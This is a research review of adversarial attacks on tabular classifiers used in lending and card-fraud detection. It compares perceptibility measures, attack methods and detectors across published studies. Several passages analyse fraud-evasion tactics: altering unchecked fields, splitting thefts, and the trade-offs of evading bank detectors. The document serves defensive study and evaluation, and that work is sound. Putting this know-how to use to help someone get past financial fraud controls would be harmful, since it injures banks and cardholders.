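| Anomaly detector | One record and a model of genuine records | An unusual value or combination of values |
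| Analyst comparing many cases | Many records, often from several weeks | The same pattern in too many of them |

Sometimes the observer does know the original. A cardholder knows what they bought. If a lender has kept an applicant's earlier form and the same person applies again a day later with a higher income, a careful clerk will notice the size of the change.

The size of a change has little effect on whether an input check catches it. Cutting a $0.50 payment by $1 breaks a rule because it makes the amount negative, while raising the payment by $5,000 may break no rule.

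A human reviewer may never see the altered record. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, describe fraud systems in which staff can inspect the transactions that a model rates as risky. An attack that lowers the rating far enough evades both the model and the staff. The researchers submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without a human check.

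### Equal changes that look different

Suppose a lender's table contains income and monthly spending. Both are standardised, so each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, which means that people with high incomes nearly always spend more. An applicant starts at the mean, (0, 0), and considers three changes:

- (1, 1) raises income and spending by one standard deviation each.
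- (1, −1) raises income and lowers spending by the same amounts.
- (1, 0) raises only income.

Raising both income and spending by one unit, (1, 1), changes the same number of features as raising income and lowering spending by one unit, (1, −1), and the two changes have the same size under every ℓp norm. But many genuine applicants have a high income and high spending, and hardly any combine a high income with low spending.

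The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account. It measures how far a record is from the mean, relative to how much genuine records vary in that direction. The formula is √(u V⁻¹ uᵀ), where u is the record minus the mean and V is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the features and the covariances between them. For two standardised features with values a and b and correlation ρ, this becomes

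d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.9, the three altered records have these distances:

| Altered record | Count | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Mahalanobis distance | Genuine records at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.03 | 59% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.29 | 7% |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 4.47 | 0.005% |

The last column assumes that the two features follow a normal distribution. A detector that flags the most unusual 5% of genuine records would flag (1, −1) but not the others. Changing only income is more conspicuous than changing both features in the same direction, even though it changes fewer features and is no larger by any of the norms. An attacker who wants to look ordinary would therefore change spending too.

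The effect of a change also depends on the starting point. If the applicant starts at (1, 0) instead and raises spending by one standard deviation, the distance falls from 2.29 to 1.03, so the altered record looks more ordinary than the original. For an applicant at the mean, the same change raises the distance from 0 to 2.29. The perturbation is (0, 1) in both cases, so any measure that depends only on the perturbation gives both the same value.

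### Studies with images

The idea that small changes go unnoticed came from work on images, where researchers could test it on people. Papernot and colleagues showed human subjects digits that their saliency-map attack had altered, and people could generally still read them. This is evidence that the images kept their meaning, but not that the changes went unnoticed, since a person can read a digit that has specks on it.

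In 2018, Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter questioned whether norms measure similarity even for images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) reports their finding that two pictures can look almost the same to a person and still be far apart under a norm, for example when one is a rotated copy of the other. Pictures with different content can also be close together.

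Most people can tell what a picture shows and whether it looks altered, but judging a table such as a loan application takes expertise. He, Ouyang and colleagues argue, however, that people notice changes in tables more easily than in images. They illustrate this with a picture of a koala and a medical record, each shown before and after an attack. The change to the medical record is obvious, but only because the reader can compare the two versions.

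### Fields that reviewers check

Ballet and colleagues accept that the reviewer sees only the altered record and ask which parts of it the reviewer will examine. A loan officer is likely to verify an applicant's income, but not the number of pets. They therefore weight each change by the importance of its feature to an expert:

perceptibility = √((v1·δ1)² + ... + (vd·δd)²),

where vi is the importance of feature i. If income has a weight of 0.9 and pets a weight of 0.1, moving income by 0.2 gives a perceptibility of 0.18, and moving pets by 1 gives only 0.1.

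Their attack, LowProFool, follows the gradient of the model's loss and penalises perceptibility at every step. It keeps each value within the range found in the data. Among all the altered records that fool the model, it then returns the one with the lowest perceptibility. Ballet and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, which minimises the unweighted L2 norm, on neural networks trained on four sets of financial data:

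| Data | L2, LowProFool | L2, DeepFool | Weighted L2, LowProFool | Weighted L2, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian credit | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

On all four, LowProFool made larger changes with a lower weighted norm. It succeeded on 86–97% of records, compared with nearly 100% for DeepFool.

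If the weights describe what experts check, a larger change can be less conspicuous than a smaller one. But no expert looked at any of the records. Ballet and colleagues set each weight from the correlation between the feature and the outcome, and they note that other models of an expert's knowledge are possible. They also dropped all categorical features without a natural order. LowProFool was bound to do well in this comparison, because it minimises the weighted norm and DeepFool doesn't. The weighted norm also ignores correlations between features, so it gives the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same value.

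Ballet and colleagues judged whether the changes were small in practice by comparing them with the distance from each original record to the nearest other record. The average weighted change was 5.9% of this distance on the credit card data but about four times the distance on the Australian data, where an altered record typically differed more from its original than the nearest other customer's record did.

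Cartella and colleagues treat a reviewer's attention and a feature's importance to the model as separate quantities. In their distance, the weight of a feature is α + β·v if reviewers check it and β·(1 − v) if they don't, where v is its importance to the model. With α = β = 0.5, this gives:

| Feature | Important to the model (v = 0.8) | Unimportant to the model (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 0.9 | 0.6 |
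| Not checked | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An attacker can most easily change features that influence the model but that nobody checks. LowProFool cannot favour such features, because it is built on the assumption that experts check whatever correlates with the outcome.

Cartella and colleagues tested the distance on the German credit data, treating applications from bad credit risks as fraud. They attacked 82 applications that their tree-based model had correctly flagged, using adapted versions of three attacks on images. The boundary attack starts from a record that the model accepts and moves it back towards the original. HopSkipJump does the same but uses queries to estimate which way to move. ZOO estimates the gradient from the model's scores. All three succeeded on every application, whichever distance they used. The table shows how many checked fields they changed in total:

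| Attack | Ordinary distance | Reviewer-aware distance | Reviewer-aware distance, fixed fields protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The new distance reduced the number of checked fields changed by 64% for the boundary attack but by only about 16% for the other two. The choice of attack mattered more than the distance. ZOO with its ordinary distance changed an average of 1.9 checked fields per application, fewer than the 2.6 changed by the boundary attack with the new distance. The last column shows the results when the attacks could not change fields such as age and credit history.

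These numbers depend on the assumption that reviewers check ten of the 20 fields, including the credit amount and the purpose of the loan. No reviewers took part in the experiment. In one application, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192. Cartella and colleagues call such examples highly imperceptible, but a reviewer who looked up the account would find the false entry even if it were the only change.

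### Measuring several properties at once

He, Ouyang and colleagues propose seven properties of an imperceptible attack and measure four of them. Sparsity is the number of changed features, and proximity is the size of the perturbation under L2 or L∞. Sensitivity gives more weight to changes in features that vary little. Deviation is the Mahalanobis length of the perturbation. They use individual cases to judge the other three, which are whether the attack leaves immutable features unchanged, keeps values feasible and preserves relations between features.

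They ran five attacks against three kinds of model on five datasets. Against logistic regression on breast cancer data, which have 30 numeric features, four of the attacks had these averages (PGD had the same results as FGSM):

| Attack | Changed features | L2 | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 29.8 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| LowProFool | 30.0 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| FGSM | 30.0 | 1.53 | 0.71 |
| DeepFool | 30.0 | 1.70 | 0.84 |

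Carlini and Wagner's attack, C&W, looks for a small L2 perturbation that fools the model. All the attacks changed nearly every feature, so the number of changed features can't explain why DeepFool's deviation was four times that of C&W.

Average L2 did much better, ranking the attacks in the same order as average deviation in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence for measuring size than it appears, because both measures depend on the difference between the altered record and the original, and deviation only weights the directions differently. In the lending example, raising spending by one standard deviation gives a deviation of 2.29 whether it makes the applicant look stranger or more ordinary. The agreement therefore doesn't show that a detector without access to the original would rank the attacks in this way.

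The published deviations are also lower than the formula allows. On the diabetes data, FGSM had an average sensitivity of 1.69 over eight features, so the largest change to a single feature must average at least 0.21 standard deviations. A Mahalanobis length can't be less than that largest change. The published value is 0.14, so the study may have scaled the deviations in some other way. The published deviations are safer to use for ranking attacks than as distances.

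No attack had both the highest success rate and the best imperceptibility. Against the neural network on the Adult income data, C&W had an average L2 of 0.19 and succeeded on 45% of records, while PGD had an average L2 of 0.57 and succeeded on 85%. Part of the L2 gap arises because the averages include failed attempts, which may have moved the record very little. For the three attacks without a size limit, successful attempts tended to have higher proximity, deviation and sensitivity values than failed ones, which supports a trade-off between success and imperceptibility.

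An observer could notice some changes without seeing the original record. In a record from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, DeepFool changed the defendant's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "Greater than 45". Anyone who reads both fields can see the contradiction. In a diabetes record, LowProFool raised the body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1 and lowered insulin from 45 to 2.65. A doctor would probably question both values.

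Other changes may leave a record that looks normal. On the Adult data, DeepFool changed a person's race in 9.95% of its attacks on the neural network and their sex in 5.3%. He, Ouyang and colleagues count this as a violation of immutability, but an observer can notice the change only if they know the person or have an identity document.

LowProFool also shows why hiding an attack from one observer may expose it to another. It is designed to minimise what an expert would notice, but its average deviation was higher than DeepFool's in five of the six comparisons. The comparison in the table above is the exception.

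### Attacks that stay among genuine records

The attack by He, Stevens and colleagues is designed to produce plausible records. They train a neural network called a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record to 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructs it. The attack changes these numbers instead of the record itself, and the network turns the result back into a full record. Because the network was trained on genuine records, it should produce combinations of values that resemble them. Researchers call such attacks on-manifold because they are meant to stay in the part of the feature space that genuine data occupy.

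To identify outliers, He, Stevens and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance between the compressed version of the altered record and the centre of the training data. This matches the position of a real detector better than measuring from the original does. They then report the share of all attempts that both fool the model and stay inside the distribution. The results for one type of neural network were:

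| Data | Outliers, FGSM | Outliers, on-manifold attack | Successes inside the distribution, FGSM | Successes inside the distribution, on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 78.2% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 100% | 17.8% | 0% | 80.6% |
| German credit | 78.0% | 0% | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| Electricity prices | 0% | 3.0% | 59.6% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 5.5% | 77.0% | 85.8% |
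| Forest cover | 100% | 36.1% | 0% | 56.7% |

FGSM used the same size limit, ε = 0.5, on every dataset. On two datasets, none of the altered records were outliers, and on two others, all of them were. A size limit alone is therefore a very poor guide to whether altered records will look genuine.

The on-manifold attack is limited by how accurately its network reconstructs the records. With only 1,000 records in the German credit data, the network correctly reconstructed about 74% of the categorical values. The attack produced no outliers there, but it succeeded on only 9.4% of records, compared with 98.7% for FGSM.

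The test also favours the on-manifold attack, which penalises movement in the same compressed space where the test checks for outliers. A detector trained separately could give different results. The test may also be too lenient, because the printed formula compares the Mahalanobis distance with a cut-off meant for the squared distance. For 16 compressed numbers, this makes the cut-off 26.3 instead of 5.1. If the code follows the printed formula, it would miss many records that a correct 95% test would flag.

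### Seven changed features against 103

Itzhakev and colleagues, in the 2025 revision of their study, checked the altered records with detectors that had no part in creating them. They attacked four tree-based models on three datasets:

| Data | Task | Features | Mutable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Recognise hateful users | 115 | 109 |
| Intensive care | Predict whether a patient dies | 74 | 45 |
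| Video | Predict high or low resolution | 23 | 9 |

The boundary attack and HopSkipJump could query the target without limit. The other attacks were transfer attacks, which defeat a substitute neural network and then query the target once. Four of these chose features by importance and one chose them at random.

On the Twitter data, transfer attacks changed about seven features and query attacks about 103. The number of queries also varied enormously:

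| Data | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 275–310 | about 120,000 | 1 |
| Intensive care | 902–3,532 | 119,000–122,000 | 1 |
| Video | 57,600–60,200 | 16,300–118,400 | 1 |

The query attacks succeeded on at least 97.9% of the Twitter and intensive-care records. Transfer attacks succeeded on between 2.7% and 85.7% of the Twitter records, depending on the target and the method of choosing features. Query attacks took an average of 518 seconds per record and transfer attacks 244, but 240 of those 244 seconds went into training models that the attacker could reuse. With the training time spread over 1,000 records, a transfer attack would take just over three seconds per record.

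Itzhakev and colleagues used two anomaly detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that take few splits to separate from the rest. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each record, and flags those it reconstructs badly. They trained both detectors separately for each class and compared an altered record with genuine records of the class the model now assigned it, because a hateful user who passes as harmless should look like a harmless user. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 5% of genuine records.

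The detectors flagged these shares of the successful attacks:

| Data | Attack | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Boundary | 100% | 50% |
| Twitter | HopSkipJump | about 50% or less | about 50% or less |
| Twitter | Transfer, random features | 14–29% | 20–40% |
| Twitter | Transfer, important features | 0–20% | 0–25% |
| Intensive care | Boundary | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| Intensive care | HopSkipJump | 20–30% | rarely above 10–15% |
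| Intensive care | Transfer, random features | 50–65% | low |
| Intensive care | Transfer, important features | below 30% | below 30% |
| Video | Boundary | at most 20–25% | lower |
| Video | HopSkipJump | slightly lower than boundary | lower |
| Video | Transfer, all versions | close to 0% | close to 0% |

On the Twitter data, attacks that changed fewer features were harder to detect, as is usually assumed. But the number of changed features doesn't explain the difference between the two query attacks. Both changed far more features than the transfer attacks did, yet the isolation forest caught every record from the boundary attack and at most about half of those from HopSkipJump.

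L2 can explain that difference, because the boundary attack generally moved records further. It doesn't explain how often the detectors caught HopSkipJump on Twitter. HopSkipJump typically had a lower median L2 than most of the transfer attacks on the Twitter and intensive-care data, but on Twitter the detectors caught it more often. (Itzhakev and colleagues report larger L2 distances for query attacks than for transfer attacks in their statistical comparison of the groups, which is hard to reconcile with these medians.) On the video data, the boundary attack made smaller changes by L2 than the transfer attacks against two of the four models, but the detectors still flagged some of its records and almost none of those from the transfer attacks. They also caught some transfer attacks with very small L2 distances on other data.

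Neither measure consistently predicted detection. On Twitter, attacks that changed fewer features were detected less often, but this may partly reflect which records each attack succeeded on. The detection rates cover only successful attacks, and a transfer attack may succeed mainly on records that were easy to alter. Against the random forest, the version that chose features at random succeeded on about five of 182 Twitter records (2.7%).

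An average detection rate can also differ greatly from the rate a particular attacker faces. The autoencoder caught 50% of the boundary attacks on Twitter, but every attack it caught came from just one of the two classes. Someone who wants a hateful account to pass as harmless cares only about attacks in that direction, where the detection rate is close to either 0% or 100%.

Itzhakev and colleagues added a detector that examines how much each feature contributed to the model's output, as calculated by a method called SHAP, instead of the record's values. It flags a record if any contribution is outside the range for genuine records of the same class. Its results often contradicted those of the other two detectors. For boundary attacks on the XGBoost model for Twitter, the isolation forest flagged nearly everything and the SHAP detector only 26.4%. For one transfer attack on video data, the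 SHAP detector flagged 90.3% and the other two almost nothing.

Detection also depends on which genuine records are used for comparison. The SHAP detector flagged none of the boundary attacks on the random forest for video when it compared them with genuine records of both classes, but it flagged 66.6% when it compared them only with genuine records of the class that the model had assigned. The altered records and their distances from the originals were the same in both tests.

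### Patterns across many records

An analyst who compares many cases can notice an attack even if every record in it looks plausible. Suppose a fraudster changes only the email provider in each of 500 payments, using the same little-known provider every time. Each payment has a count of one changed feature, but the analyst may wonder why that provider has suddenly gained 500 customers.

Some attacks leave such a pattern by design. In two COMPAS records that He, Ouyang and colleagues print, DeepFool changed the age to 18, the number of earlier offences to 38 and the length of stay to 799. In two diabetes records, LowProFool set glucose to 199.00 and body mass index to 67.10. LowProFool limits each value to the range found in the data, so records it pushes far in the same direction end up with the same numbers. A doctor might accept one patient with a glucose level of 199, but an analyst would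 notice dozens with identical extreme readings.

The attacker's queries also leave a pattern in the target's query log. A boundary attack on the Twitter models sent about 300 variants of one record, and HopSkipJump sent about 120,000. An analyst with access to the log could find these attempts even if the final record looked normal. Transfer attacks avoid this because they query the target only once. The number of features changed in the final record and the size of those changes don't show how many variants the attacker tried. The studies in this section calculate conspicuousness one record at a time, so they don't measure what an analyst could find in the log.

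### The case for count and size

The best argument for the two measures is that a small change to a plausible record often leaves it plausible. For a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, this follows from the mathematics. If the original has distance d, the altered record has a distance of at most

d + ‖δ‖2 / s,

where s is the smallest standard deviation of genuine records in any direction. In the lending example, s is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 can raise the distance by at most 0.32. A strict enough limit on size therefore does keep a plausible record plausible. How strict it must be depends on the data. With a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same perturbation could raise the distance by 1.

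The argument also requires the original record to look plausible. An attacker typically starts from a fraudulent record, which may already look suspicious and still look suspicious after a small change. Lowering a strange $9,000 payment to $8,990 may get it past the classifier, but a reviewer will find it just as strange.

Counting changed features has a similar justification, since changing fewer fields tends to break fewer relations between them. But the observer can also compare a false field with the unchanged ones, and so notice the 18-year-old in the over-45 category.

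A second argument is that detectors disagree too much for any of them to serve as the standard. An attacker who doesn't know whether the bank uses an isolation forest or an autoencoder can't optimise against the right one. A researcher who reports the detection rate for only one detector may have measured a peculiarity of that detector. The number of changed features and the size of the changes don't depend on the choice of detector, so other researchers can reproduce them. This is a good reason to report them, but it doesn't show that they measure how noticeable the changes are.

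A detector can flag an altered payment without anyone noticing it. Suppose a detector catches half of all altered payments and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Among a million genuine payments and 100 altered ones, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms and 50 correct ones. Staff would find about one attack for every thousand alarms they investigated, and a bank that couldn't afford that many investigations would have to raise the detector's threshold. More altered payments would then go unnoticed, even though the attacker's changes were the same.

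## Fraud detection

A bank's fraud classifier uses the details of the current payment and figures on the card's activity over the last hour, day or month. One new payment changes many of those figures. The number of changed features and the size of the change therefore both depend on whether a researcher measures only the few fields that the fraudster fills in or all the columns that the classifier uses.

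### Who sets each field

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, divide the features of a card payment by what the fraudster can control and know:

| Features | Example | What the fraudster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Amount | Choose the value |
| Known but fixed | Card brand | Change it only by using another card |
| Unknown | Number of recent payments | Influence it through new payments, usually without seeing it |

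The bank computes most of the unknown features from the card's history. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* creates six columns for each customer's number of payments and average payment amount over three periods. Three more columns record how much fraud has occurred at the shop's payment terminal, so a fraudster who picks a different shop changes all three.

In online banking, the fraudster may control even less. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker who makes transfers from a victim's account can freely choose only the amount and the time. The money has to go to an accomplice's account, which the victim has never paid before. One of the paper's feature sets consists of the amount and 26 features computed from transaction history. An attacker who changes only the amount can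 alter up to 16 of the classifier's 27 features, because the running totals, the averages and the distances from those averages all depend on the amount.

Attacks on public data often ignore which features a fraudster can set directly. In a widely used set of European card payments, 28 of the 30 features are principal components, which are mixtures of the original columns that hide what those columns were. A fraudster cannot set these components directly, but *Foe for Fraud* (2025) shows an altered payment in which they change by about 2.2 each. The amount stays nearly the same. The time also changes by 2.2, which looks negligible only because the data record time in seconds.

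### From one payment to many columns

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) change the raw fields and then update the columns computed from them. For example, if $1,200 has been charged to a card in the last hour, including the current payment of $100, a fraudster who lowers this payment to $50 also lowers the hourly total to $1,150. Changing a payment's time is more complicated, because different earlier payments may then fall within the last hour.

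Working backwards from the computed columns to the payments behind them is harder still. An attack that raises the number of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12 changes one column, but the fraudster would have to move seven more payments into that period, which would also change other totals. Some altered vectors don't correspond to any possible set of payments.

Carminati and colleagues tested what distance-based attacks could achieve if an insider wrote the computed columns directly into the bank's system. The saliency-map attack, which tries to change few features, fooled a neural network on 98.2% of frauds, but only 16.1% of the altered records also fooled a random forest. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack did worse, at 12% and 9.3%. The attacks needed large changes to the computed columns. A low count of changed features in this test doesn't mean that an ordinary fraudster would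 need little effort, because ordinary fraudsters can only submit payments.

### One payment of $500 or five of $100

A fraudster who wants $500 can take it all at once or split it. Suppose the cardholder has made 20 payments of $50 in the last 30 days, none of them today. If the bank includes the current payment in its totals, the classifier reads these values:

| Payment | Amount | Payments in 24 hours | Total in 24 hours | 30-day average |
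|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | $50 | 1 | $50 | $50.00 |
| Single theft | $500 | 1 | $500 | $71.43 |
| First of five | $100 | 1 | $100 | $52.38 |
| Second | $100 | 2 | $200 | $54.55 |
| Third | $100 | 3 | $300 | $56.52 |
| Fourth | $100 | 4 | $400 | $58.33 |
| Fifth | $100 | 5 | $500 | $60.00 |

By amount alone, each $100 payment is much closer to an ordinary payment than the $500 theft. But the fifth $100 payment has the same daily total as the single theft, and it raises the daily number of payments to five. It therefore differs from the ordinary payment in four columns, compared with three for the single theft. The single theft can also be the smaller change. If the dollar columns run from 0 to $10,000 and the daily number of payments from 0 to 20, the range-scaled L∞ distance from the ordinary payment is 0.045 for the single theft and 0.2 for the fifth small payment.

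Splitting also gives the bank five chances to catch the fraudster. If each small payment has a 10% chance of being stopped, independently of the others, the bank has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of stopping at least one. If the bank blocks the card when it first stops a payment, and the fraudster keeps the earlier proceeds, the expected take is about $369. A single $500 payment has the same expected take if the bank has a 26% chance of stopping it, so splitting is worthwhile only if the chance is higher than that. The rising number of recent payments probably makes the later small ones easier to catch, which favours the single theft.

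### Split thefts against bank detectors

Carminati and colleagues simulated thefts of different sizes against six fraud detectors, using real bank transfers and synthetic frauds. In the version described here, the attacker knew nothing about the target detector but had an older set of bank data. The attacker trained a substitute detector on these data and made only the transfers that the substitute accepted. The table shows the share of victims for whom the bank's detector caught the attack:

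| Detector | 20 transfers of €2,500 | 10 of €10,000 | 5 of €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93% | 84% | 68% |
| Active learning (learns from analysts' feedback) | 100% | 83% | 36% |
| XGBoost | 69% | 49% | 26% |
| Neural network | 44% | 27% | 22% |
| BankSealer (in use at the bank) | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Four of the detectors caught the attack more easily when the transfers were smaller, and the other two caught it less easily. Neither smaller transfers nor fewer transfers were safer for the attacker against every detector.

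The random forest results also show why evaluating one record at a time isn't enough. The share of individual transfers that got past this detector was almost the same in all three plans, at 60–63%, but the chance of catching the attacker at least once fell from 93% to 68% as the number of planned transfers fell from 20 to five.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the plans also differ in the target sum per victim (€50,000, €100,000 and €75,000) and the number of victims. The total targets are therefore €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, although the paper describes the total stolen as the same. A cleaner test would use the same sum per victim in every plan.

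Carminati and colleagues measure these attacks by how many of the planned transfers the attacker makes, how many get through, how often the bank detects the attack and how much money the bank loses. They don't use a distance. They also vary what the attacker knows. Even the least informed attacker needs a month of the victim's transfers, 18 on average, which could require malware on the victim's device. Obtaining these transfers is a large part of the effort, but counting changed features or measuring the size of the changes doesn't capture it.

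Knowing more about the detector lowered the attacker's risk of being caught but did not always increase the amount stolen. With full knowledge of the random forest, an attacker planning five transfers of €15,000 per victim made only 32% of them and stole €7.7 million in total, but was never caught. The attacker with no knowledge of the detector made 70% of the planned transfers and stole €8.1 million, but was caught in 68% of cases.

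### The amount is also the prize

Norms assign the same size to a $50 increase and a $50 decrease in a payment, but a decrease also lowers what the fraudster gains. If a $500 payment has a 60% chance of getting through, its expected value to the fraudster is $300. Cutting the payment to $400 is worthwhile only if the chance rises above 75%.

When an attacker lowers the payment amount, the size of the change in raw dollars equals the proceeds lost. When the attacker raises it, the change is extra profit if the payment succeeds, so an attack that minimises the size of the change needlessly gives up money whenever the classifier would also accept a larger amount. Standardising the amount makes this harder to see, because the result no longer shows how many dollars the attacker gave up.

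Some studies express results in money, but from the bank's perspective. Baviskar reports that small changes to credit records raised the expected loss on a loan portfolio by about 5%. This figure doesn't show how much the attackers spent or gained.

### Putting prices on raw fields

Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and gave each kind of change a cost in points. They apply these costs only to the raw fields, because fraudsters can manipulate only those. The costs are illustrative and, unlike the dollar prices of Kireev and colleagues, only relative:

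| Change | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, with the other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

As with the dollar prices, two easy changes (7 points for the network details and the location) score much lower than one hard change (33 points for a new card number). Either kind of new card also resets the card's history columns, since the bank has seen no recent payments from it.

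The effort score for changing a payment's amount depends on the ratio of the new amount to the original, which can range from 0.02 to 5. Halving a $100 payment scores the same as doubling it, so a reduction scores more per dollar. Melo and colleagues assign points to increases as well because finding an amount that works takes trial and error, which can get cards blocked. If the maximum of 26 points applies to a cut to 2% of the original, cutting a $500 payment to $100 scores about 11 points, a third of the score for a new card number.

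They tested these costs on about 34 million online card payments, using a classifier with roughly 250 computed features. Getting a new card number and switching to a different card were both very effective attacks. They then trained the classifier on attacks with different budgets. Training with a budget of 65 points gave about as much protection as training with 82, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of change. A budget of 30, which is too small to get a new card, gave better protection against low-budget attacks. A larger budget therefore mattered mainly when it allowed the attacker to make a new kind of change.

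Adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks, but it made the classifier perform 4–7% worse on unaltered payments.

### The same budget under different rules

A size budget can give very different results depending on how a study handles feasibility and mutable features. *FraudBench* tests this on four public datasets:

| Data | Task | Records | Columns after encoding | Fraud or default rate |
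|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card fraud | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payment fraud | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% |
| LCLD | Loan default | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20.0% |
| Sparkov | Simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% |

The benchmark uses a random tenth of each dataset and reserves a fifth of that for testing. It covers a neural network, the tree-based model XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of these two and a logistic regression. The budget is an L∞ limit of 0.1 after standardising the numbers and one-hot encoding the categories. *FraudBench* compares three protocols:

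- Under protocol A, the attack ignores the rules.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and then discards records that break a rule.
- Protocol C builds the rules into the attack. Its first version, C1, repairs certain broken rules after each step. C2 also stops the attacker from changing immutable features.

The main comparison uses a gradient-based attack on the neural network. The table shows how many altered records both changed the model's answer and satisfied all the rules, averaged over three runs:

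| Data | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

CCFD serves as a control. Its columns are mostly principal components, so it has no meaningful rules, and protocols A and B give identical results.

On the loan data, one rule accounts for much of the difference. The monthly instalment must equal

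L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where L is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the loan to $10,500 but leaves the instalment alone, the record is impossible. C1 corrects the instalment to $348.75, which adds a changed feature, as in the body mass index example.

Limiting the attacker to mutable features then raised the number of feasible successes from 2,071.0 under C1 to 2,832.3 under C2. The attack changed almost the same number of answers in both cases, but only 73.2% of the roughly 2,829 changed answers under C1 came from feasible records, compared with all of them under C2. The limit probably stopped the attack from altering credit-history fields, such as the number of open accounts, and breaking the rules that apply to them.

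On the IEEE-CIS payments, the same limit nearly eliminated the attack, reducing the total number of changed answers from about 198 to 4.3. *FraudBench* attributes this to the model's reliance on columns that a fraudster can't change. The loan model relied more on fields that applicants fill in themselves, such as the loan amount and income.

These results show that a size budget doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is. The budget itself may also have differed between protocols. The published equations apply the limit of 0.1 before the repair, so a corrected instalment can end up further than 0.1 from its original value. Applying the limit first also prevents changes of category, because 0.1, like the L∞ budget of 0.3 discussed earlier, is too small for a switch, and the repair restores the original category. If the code follows the equations, the 93.7 successes on IEEE-CIS came entirely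 from changes to numeric features, and the attack left out options open to a fraudster who could easily switch a category.

*FraudBench* counts any change in a record's predicted class as a success, which may include good loans that the model now rejects. Only changes from "fraud" or "default" to the safe class would help an attacker.

The choice of protocol changed which model looked most robust. In another attack on IEEE-CIS, one that uses only the model's outputs, the neural network performed best and XGBoost worst under protocol A. Under protocol B, the two swapped places. Filtering had removed so many altered records that the neural network scored almost the same with the attack (0.432) as without it (0.433), so protocol B mostly ranked the models by their ordinary performance.

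Clipping numbers more than three standard deviations from the mean gave no reliable benefit as a defence. An attack that moves each number by at most 0.1 rarely needs to push one past that limit. Small changes therefore avoided this check, but this is little evidence that they would escape other observers. Adversarial training worked better on the three datasets with rules. On the loan data under C2, it raised the neural network's score from 0.105 to 0.316.

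*FraudBench* describes its budget as a stress test rather than a model of attackers' costs, and recommends adding budgets based on money and profit.

### Attacks with no original payment

A fraudster with a stolen card can create a new payment instead of altering an existing one. The number of changed features and the size of the changes are then undefined, because there is no original record to compare with the payment. Lunghi and colleagues study this case with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries payments and learns from whether the bank accepts them.

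They measure effort by the number of frauds submitted. The table shows the attack's success rate on simulated card payments, compared with the best of several simple attacks that imitate genuine payments:

| Detector | Features the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Only those of the payment itself | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
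| Neural network | All | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Only those of the payment itself | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Unlike the learning attack, the imitation attack needs a sample of genuine payments. Removing the attacker's control over the history columns protected the random forest but not the neural network, so the number of features an attacker can change doesn't by itself show how hard the attack is.

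Most of the fraudster's effort comes at the start. Against the random forest in the first row, about 45 of the first 300 payments succeeded, compared with about 2,630 (88%) of the last 3,000. The bank declined about 1,000 payments in total, and in this model it can block the card each time. If it did, the blocked cards would cost the fraudster about $20,000, at the $20 a card that Kireev and colleagues assume.

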